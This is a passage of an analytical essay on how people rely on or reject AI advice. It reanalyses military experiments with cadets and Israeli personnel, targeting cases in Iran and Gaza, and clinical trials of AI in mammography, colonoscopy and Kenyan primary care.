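Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave civilians a task somewhat closer to a soldier's. Their survey experiment, run in 2022 and published in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew least about AI to reject its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to do neither. They reported that automation bias followed a pattern like this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

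Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The last five were harder, and some of these hid one of the three features completely. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser on screen as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. They randomized the source, description and correctness of the advice.

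| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the main comparison | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice in easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
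| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice in easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates, one about twice as high as the other, and does not explain the difference. Cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public in both sets.

The two pairs of rates for wrong advice are easier to reconcile. Both come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The lower pair appears to be a share of all the AI advice in those rounds, and the higher pair is a share of the wrong advice alone. The AI was wrong about half the time, which would explain why the higher pair is about double the lower.

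Even the higher pair of rates understates the harm from wrong advice, because wrong advice can only do harm when the first answer was right. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, the public gave up a correct answer roughly 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it (18.2 ÷ 0.52), and the cadets roughly 11% (8.3 ÷ 0.77). These are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

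The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. If about half the advice was correct, rejecting correct advice in 45% of all cases with advice would mean that both groups turned down some 90% of the correct advice they received. More likely, the count includes people who kept their first answer because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. Their conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice is therefore doubtful.

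Comparing AI advisers with human ones is a cleaner test of algorithm aversion, and neither group treated the two significantly differently. The public changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds with an AI and 11.1% with a human analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5% of rounds with an AI and 6.1% with an analyst. Young people seem to reject advice about an aircraft about as often when it comes from a human analyst as when it comes from an AI.

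Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence in an adviser matches its accuracy. In this experiment, however, an adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more likely to be right than one described as untested. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but this would protect them only if such descriptions were true. A manufacturer that exaggerated its test results could mislead cadets more easily than it could mislead the public.

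Similarly, the cadets' low switching rate doesn't show that they had good judgment. On a question with two answers, advice that is right half the time gives no information, so anyone who does better than chance should ignore it. A participant who stubbornly rejected all advice would score as well as one who recognized that this advice was useless. Armed forces usually buy an agent because it is better at the task than their personnel, and the experiment can't show whether cadets would accept advice from such an agent.

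The two groups also differed in more than military education. The public's 52% in practice was barely better than guessing, so many of them had little basis for rejecting the advice. The cadets were all in one country and 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI is still limited. They also used a statistical model (a regression) to adjust for practice accuracy, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it. After this adjustment, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 40% of those for the public.

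That adjustment makes it less likely that the cadets did better merely because they were better at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training in military decisions and in AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but in their model people with more AI background were no less likely to follow it, which weakens that explanation. The study cannot show what about the cadets made the difference. None of them had yet served as an officer, and the researchers call for the same experiment with mid- and late-career officers.

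Asking soldiers how much they trust AI would not establish whether the results hold for them. Cadets and the public had similar average trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), but one group followed wrong advice about half as often as the other. So far, surveys of serving personnel have mostly measured attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) examined what shapes US service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions, and the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* varied nine features of military AI to test which made troops willing to work with it.

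### Cadets with a labelled video feed

In an experiment funded by the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each cadet played a gunner who controlled a weapon remotely and was protecting colleagues on foot. In each of 12 filmed clips, lasting about 20 seconds, a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

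The researchers labelled some clips themselves, imitating Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video. Some labels were deliberately false. A decision counted as correct if the cadet shot a person with a weapon or spared a person without one. The labels had no significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly. After testing 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested 27 more. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

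Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that some cadets may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. They also suggest that people may prefer their own eyesight to an unfamiliar technology, even if they believe it is usually accurate.

However, the cadets could not always rely on their own eyes. In half the clips the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, and cadets shot most of the people who were holding one. The researchers' model estimates that in clear film cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the stranger held a rifle, but only a 32% chance if he held the camera. In blurred film the chances were 87% and 20%. These estimates are for a stranger in military clothing with a false label, but a correct label would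 hardly have changed them in the clear film.

The report nonetheless describes the cadets as hesitant to fire, saying that in clear film they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the camera result. The results would be consistent if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% the share of shots that were correct. On that reading, cadets seldom held fire on an armed person, and almost a third of their shots were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

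If so, the cadets made a mistake that a label reading "camera" might have prevented, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding out whether it did. The statistical model estimates one average effect of labels across all the clips in a series. Because cadets nearly always recognised the rifle, labels could add little in those clips, and averaging would dilute any benefit in the camera clips. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. It does show that trained people may disregard an agent when they feel sure of what they have seen, and that their confidence can be mistaken.

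### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to actual targeting than any of these. Its abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced it.

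Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment that matches this one, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes their plan to have military personnel assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky says more detailed information eliminated the gap, which is a stronger claim than the abstract's that explanations reduced it. He also says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

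The study compares approval of strikes by the source of the information, whereas Holbrook's and Kahn's teams measured how people respond when an agent is wrong. A group can be averse to algorithms by the first measure and still rely on them too much by the second. Suppose a system and a human analyst propose the same 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound. Officers approve 95 when the analyst proposes them and 90 when the system does. A comparison by source would record algorithm aversion, yet at least ten of the 90 strikes approved from the system would be unsound. The officers would be relying too much on both sources, though slightly less on the system.

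A preference for human sources is not necessarily an error. An officer might think a target has a 0.95 probability of being genuine when an analyst proposes it and a 0.90 probability when the system does. If the officer requires a probability of at least 0.50 to approve a strike, both proposals pass. If many civilians live nearby and the threshold rises to 0.909, only the analyst's proposal passes. *Black Box Warfare* found a gap between the two sources mainly in scenarios with high collateral damage, and this reasoning would produce the same pattern without any prejudice against machines. Whether the officer's estimates are reasonable depends on how often each source is right.

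Explanations raise a similar question. If officers approve more recommendations when given more detail about the basis for them, they may have checked the recommendations and found them sound, or the detail may have made the recommendations look more convincing. To tell which, researchers would have to include recommendations that the details reveal to be wrong and count how many officers reject them.

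One reader of Schneier's post, summarising the article's tables, wrote that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is accurate, a recommendation's chance of approval would depend partly on who was on duty. Another reader wondered whether soldiers who knew that researchers were watching were more careful than they would be at work, which the experiment cannot rule out.

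### How much depends on the people

The studies differ in whether participants could check the advice, which may matter as much as whether they were soldiers.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | No, the mark had disappeared | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Followed 8% and 18% of wrong AI advice |
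| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Cadets | Yes, by watching the film | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | More easily when the system explained itself | Approved fewer strikes from the system than from human analysts |

Lay people doing Holbrook's task, who had only a fading memory of a symbol to go on, deferred in about 60% of disagreements or more. When lay people could examine an aircraft, they gave up a correct answer to an AI perhaps 35% of the time. The measures are not identical, but a difference of this size between two groups of civilians suggests that the task has a strong effect. Cadets who examined the same aircraft gave up a correct answer perhaps 11% of the time, so it also matters who does the task. Nobody has yet tested cadets or officers on Holbrook's task, which would show whether they keep their own answers when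 they have nothing to check.

In real targeting, the person who approves a strike is often more like the drone operator in that experiment than the gunner in the Australian one. An officer at a headquarters may see a location, a score and a short summary rather than an armed man walking towards a colleague. The results from cadets who could see for themselves may therefore make decisions based on intelligence files look better than they are. The Israeli study used such a system and found aversion, but did not establish how often its participants would have approved a strike on the wrong person.

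### What the operational record shows

Armed forces now use these systems on a far larger scale than any experiment. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. An article on a Georgia Tech (2026) site, by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, cites *Washington Post* reporting that the United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. The military combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and rank targets. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*, calls the campaign the first large-scale use of generative AI for targeting against a sovereign state.

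Such figures describe output and reveal little about reliance. The public record rarely includes the counts needed to calculate an over-reliance rate, and it is biased towards cases in which officers accepted a wrong recommendation. A strike on the wrong building leaves wreckage and witnesses, but when an officer rejects a correct recommendation, the target survives and outsiders seldom learn that there was a recommendation.

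The strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war shows how hard it is to establish an agent's role, even in a notorious case. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to faulty historical data, consistent with press reports of outdated intelligence, and calls it a human error caused by a lack of diligence. It adds that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking or modelling the target or in choosing the weapon, but this is the research institute's inference, not an official finding. It does not establish that an agent recommended the school, or that an officer who doubted the target deferred to a machine.

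Human and machine error may also be hard to separate in a case like this. If analysts left an old record in a database and software used it to rank targets, the software could have worked as designed and still made a wrong recommendation. An officer who approved it would have followed bad advice, whether or not the officer trusted it because it came from a machine. To decide whether automation bias played a part, investigators would need to know what the screen displayed, what other information was available and whether the officer would have questioned the same record from a human analyst.

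In Gaza, Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Lavender gives each Palestinian a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Press accounts that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target suggest automation bias. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

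If that is right, the problem is the threshold rather than the judgment of the people who applied it. A soldier ordered to treat a score above a certain level as sufficient does not show automation bias by obeying, however many civilians die. The two explanations call for different remedies. Training in the limits of AI might help a soldier who trusts the screen too much, but it would not stop a commander from setting the required score too low.

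The NZ Herald also reports that documents for senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how intelligence had been obtained, including whether it came from human analysts. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* could be warier of the system than of an analyst only because they knew which of the two they were dealing with. A commander who receives a list of targets without knowing which ones a machine proposed can't be warier of those, even if he would have wanted to be.

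In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The case is often said to show the opposite error, algorithm aversion, but the outcome alone does not establish that the crew was averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of the harm such aversion can do. They write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgment. But the crew may instead have misread the display, believed a conflicting report from a colleague, or seen what they expected to see during a battle. Only evidence of what they saw and understood could distinguish aversion from these alternatives.

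Systems like these may also affect civilians even if they don't change how anyone responds to a recommendation. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces have often left such targets alone because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. This argument is theoretical, as he says, but it limits what his own experiment can show. If officers approved 80% of the analysts' proposals and only 60% of the system's, approved strikes would still rise from 80 to about 11,000 a year. An experiment that shows every participant the same number of proposals can't measure this increase.

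## Do the results hold in clinical practice?

Medical records can often provide the counts that are missing from the public record of targeting. If a radiologist clears a woman's scan and she then develops breast cancer, a cancer registry records the diagnosis, and researchers can look up who read the scan and whether software helped. Hospitals have also adopted some of the kinds of agent that researchers had tested in laboratories, so laboratory and clinical results can be compared directly.

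The comparisons give mixed results. Software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans looked promising in the laboratory, but large studies of American clinics found no benefit. A newer system did help in Swedish breast screening. In Kenya, a language model improved clinicians' decisions but made no measurable difference to their patients' health over the next two weeks.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

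A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious-looking areas, and the radiologist decides whether any need further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, after promising studies on test sets of images. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe how quickly it then spread. In 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

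Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a large study of CAD in ordinary use, published in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during those years, and the team compared those clinics' results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it.

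| | Fenton's team: before CAD | Fenton's team: after CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | Lehman and colleagues: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

After the seven clinics in the 2007 study adopted CAD, they recalled more women and performed 20% more biopsies per mammogram, but they found hardly any more cancers. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer were screened using CAD. Fenton's team estimated that clinics would have to recall 157 women because of CAD, and take biopsies from 15 of them, to find one additional cancer. By the threshold rule, using CAD is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 156 times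 as bad as a needless recall, even if we ignore the biopsies, whereas the screening programme in our earlier example used a ratio of 20.

Lehman and colleagues found no such increase in false alarms, but they found no benefit either. Their study covered a later period, when images were digital instead of film and radiologists had had more time to get used to the software. They also repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year with CAD, in case inexperience was hiding a benefit, and the results stayed the same.

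With CAD, radiologists detected more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it), but not a greater number of invasive cancers. Early detection may save some of these women, while others may be treated for a growth that would never have harmed them. Both outcomes count equally toward the detection rate.

Some practice studies were more favourable. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a 2008 article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reported on a study led by Gromet in which CAD raised the sensitivity of a single radiologist with only a small increase in recalls. Sensitivity also rose in Fenton's data, so the two teams disagreed mainly about how many extra false alarms came with it. Neither these teams nor Lehman and colleagues assigned CAD at random, so the clinics or radiologists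 that used it may differ from those that didn't.

Whether CAD counts as a success also depends on what it replaces. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford to have two radiologists read each scan, and that CAD offered a comparable benefit. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. A programme that already pays for two readers would gain even if CAD only matched their results, because it could save the second reader's time, whereas a clinic with one reader has to find additional cancers to justify the cost.

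### Why the early laboratory results misled

According to Lehman and colleagues, the early studies that supported CAD measured how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. A mark helps a patient only if the radiologist would otherwise have missed the cancer and then acts on the mark. The studies therefore measured the agent's performance alone, but people took them as evidence about how the radiologist and the agent perform together.

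When researchers measured radiologists and CAD together, the laboratory results were closer to those in the clinic. Lehman and colleagues cite a large study of digital mammograms that was a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret stored images. CAD neither improved nor worsened the radiologists' interpretations. The history of CAD does not show that laboratory experiments in general predict nothing about practice.

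The high base rate of cancer in laboratory sets also made the early results look better. Suppose a set has 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologist misses 20% of the cancers, or ten, and the software marks all ten. If the software puts four marks on each mammogram, one mark in 40 points to a cancer the radiologist overlooked. In a clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same miss rate and number of marks per mammogram give one overlooked cancer among 4,000 marks. The software and the radiologist perform equally well in both places, but useful marks are a hundred times rarer in the clinic. On the most optimistic view of CAD, Lehman and colleagues reach a similar figure of between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. After dismissing several thousand false marks, a radiologist may well dismiss the useful one.

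An agent can also draw attention away from what it fails to mark. In a reader study by Taplin and colleagues, cited by Lehman's team, radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. There are signs of this error of omission, described earlier, in practice too. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, that gap means about one more missed cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases.

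The gain in cancer detection expected from the early studies did not appear in clinical practice, mainly because those studies measured the wrong thing on an unrepresentative mix of cases. The laboratory finding about unmarked growths may have held, at least in the direction of the effect.

### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Working in a laboratory may change how well radiologists read even when there is no agent. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read at work. They mixed these with mammograms that none of the nine had seen, and both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. They then compared each radiologist's decisions about whom to recall with the decisions made in the clinic.

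On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. The laboratory results were therefore not a good guide to how well they performed in practice or how much they varied. The experiment changed several conditions at once, including the share of cases with cancer and whether a patient was waiting for the result, so it cannot establish which of them caused the difference.

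If people do worse in the laboratory, an agent tested there has more errors to correct, so its benefit could shrink in practice even if it worked equally well. Suppose a radiologist working alone is 75% accurate in the laboratory and 81% accurate at work, and an agent raises accuracy to 83% in both. The gain would be eight percentage points in the laboratory but only two in the clinic. Gur's team did not test an agent, so this effect is only a possibility.

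Another comparison seems to contradict Gur's. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read only those 100 images in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed only 12%.

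The two findings are compatible, because a radiologist can miss fewer cancers by recalling more women. Gur's team considered both missed cancers and false alarms, whereas the figures of 30% and 12% cover only misses. Radiologists have a good reason to recall more women in the laboratory, because cancer is more common there. For example, a faint shadow might be five times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on one without. If 0.5% of women have cancer, the shadow raises the probability of cancer to only 0.025, below our earlier programme's threshold of 0.048. If half of them do, the probability is 0.83. A radiologist may therefore be right to ignore the shadow at work but act on it in the laboratory.

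When cancer is rare, radiologists miss a larger share of cancers, which gives the agent more to find, but the agent's useful marks are also harder to pick out among the false ones. A laboratory session in which half the cases are positive misrepresents both effects. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so it is harder to predict how the agent's benefit will change in clinical practice.

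### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An agent analyses the video and highlights possible growths as they appear. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials with patients, which are much closer to clinical practice than reader studies. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

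*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes two of the trials. Repici and colleagues, with 685 patients, found that the agent raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues, with 1,058 patients, reported a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain was 14 percentage points in the first trial and 9 in the second, where the doctors started from a much lower rate. The relative gains were similar, at about 36% and 43%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a hospital can expect the agent to raise its detection rate, but it should not expect the same percentage-point gain as a trial whose doctors had a different starting rate.

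The gain in Repici's trial came mainly from small adenomas. The agent raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm from 5.8% to 10.6%. Neither trial followed patients long enough to count cancers. Removing more small adenomas may prevent some cancers, but if few of the extra adenomas would have become cancerous, cancer rates could fall much less than detection rose.

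Routine use can also make the agent's benefit look larger than it is, a problem that a trial avoids. One before-and-after study, which Sánchez considers weak evidence, found that doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies *without* the agent fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using it routinely. Suppose doctors at such a hospital now find adenomas in 28% of patients when they use the agent. Comparing current colonoscopies with and without the agent would show a gain of 5.6 percentage points, although patients are no better off than before the hospital bought it. To measure the benefit, a hospital therefore needs a record of how its doctors performed before they had the agent, or a group of doctors who have never used it.

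### A newer system in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best evidence that an agent can improve breast screening in practice. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a reading with AI. The software rated each mammogram's risk of cancer. Generally, one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the riskiest, with the software's marks to help them.

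Sánchez summarises the three analyses of the trial published so far. The first, of 80,033 women, found more cancers with AI, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The later two covered all of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial. The table below includes interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments after a clear result.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
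| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening programme found 29% more cancers without a loss of specificity, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The average number of readings per mammogram fell from two to about 1.1, so if a radiologist read every scan at least once, nearly nine in ten scans had only one reader.

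Interval cancers are a stricter test than the number of cancers detected. An agent could raise that number by finding growths that would never have caused symptoms, but interval cancers have become apparent on their own and are often dangerous. The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers, and fewer of them were invasive (75 compared with 89). The difference in the interval cancer rate was not statistically significant, although the trial did establish that the AI group's rate was not meaningfully worse.

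The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised it from about 74% to 78% (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76)). AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed anyone. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would have stayed harmless), so the benefit to survival is still unknown.

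AI helped in Sweden, while CAD had not helped in America. The Swedish software was more than a decade newer, but the workflow was different too. CAD left each radiologist to sort through its marks on every scan. The Swedish system also directed the second radiologist's time to the women most likely to have cancer. Because the trial introduced the new software and the new division of work together, it can't separate their effects.

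American radiologists also recall women on much weaker suspicion than Swedish radiologists do. In the interim analysis of MASAI, radiologists recalled about 2% of women with or without AI, while the American radiologists whom Lehman and colleagues studied recalled about 9%. American clinics also usually have one radiologist read each scan instead of two. AI might still help there, but the Swedish figures are a poor estimate of how much.

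### When the advice is wrong

The same AI system can succeed in a trial like MASAI and still cause automation bias in experiments. Sánchez describes reader studies in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. These studies measured accuracy when the AI was wrong, whereas MASAI averaged over all cases, including those in which the AI was right.

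Suppose right advice raises accuracy by G percentage points compared with no advice, wrong advice lowers it by L, and the agent is wrong in a share e of cases. The average effect is

(1 − e) × G − e × L

which is positive as long as e is below G / (G + L). If right advice adds 5 points and wrong advice takes away 9, the agent improves average accuracy as long as it is wrong in fewer than 36% of cases. An experiment with deliberately inserted errors can estimate L, but only data from practice can supply e. Like an accuracy score, the calculation gives every error the same weight.

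The error rate in practice can be far higher than a hospital expects. Sánchez cites an independent test of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model rated the patient with sepsis as more at risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six vignettes, written cases that stand in for real patients. They could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers, according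 to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. Physicians exposed to the errors scored 14 percentage points lower.

Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the difference between the groups among those who consulted it would be around 20 points. This estimate is rough because physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have differed from those who did not.

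The 14 points are the difference in scores between physicians given correct advice and those given flawed advice. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the difference does not measure how much worse flawed advice is than none. Physicians working alone might have scored 9 points above the group with flawed advice, which would mean the errors did substantial harm. They might also have scored the same as that group, in which case the errors did no harm and all 14 points came from the benefit of good advice.

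Sánchez reports that in another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic vignettes and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice adds this little, most of the gap in Qazi's trial was probably harm, though this is only tentative evidence because the GPT-4 trial used different cases and an earlier model. The GPT-4 result also fits the shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger than the human.

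Another objection to Qazi's trial is that physicians might have made the same mistakes if the errors had come from a textbook or a confident colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human source. Kahn and colleagues did make that comparison, with aircraft, and found no significant difference.

The patient is in equal danger whether physicians defer to machines in particular or accept any fluent and plausible diagnosis, but what a hospital should do depends on which is happening. If physicians defer to machines, warnings about machines may help. If they accept any plausible diagnosis, a better safeguard is to have them write down their own diagnosis first, or check the suggestion against a test result that neither they nor the model has yet seen. The training did not make the physicians immune to wrong suggestions, but the trial doesn't show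 whether it helped, because all of them had received it.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who treat people on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a tool in the electronic medical record that uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. The physicians in Qazi's trial had to decide to ask for advice, whereas AI Consult responds to what the clinician has already written.

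*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early evaluation, found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the users who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Penda had adapted the tool to the way its clinicians worked and actively encouraged them to use it. The researchers considered both steps necessary for the result, so a hospital that took neither might not get these benefits from the same model.

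*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

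ReachMD, a medical education site, reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, and that documentation and treatment planning were better with the tool. Antibiotic-related spending was lower, and clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports no statistically significant difference in patient outcomes.

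Decisions therefore improved in both studies, but a benefit to patients did not appear in both. One explanation is that better notes can make care look better than it was. If reviewers judge a visit from its record, a clinician who is prompted to write down a normal temperature may seem to have made fewer errors than one who took the temperature but didn't record it.

The trial may also have been too small to detect the benefit one could reasonably expect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, a difference of 0.26 percentage points. With roughly 4,800 patients in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of more than 0.5 points in either direction, and the margin is even wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.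 The true benefit could be smaller than 0.26 points, since many patients recover even after the wrong treatment. The trial makes a large short-term benefit or harm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

The trial's main measure also covered only two weeks, which can be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard an unusual whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect and prescribed medication. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One case can't show how often the tool sends a healthy child to a specialist. But if the infant had gone home and stayed well for 14 days, the case would not have counted as a treatment failure under the trial's main measure.

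## Do higher stakes make people more careful?

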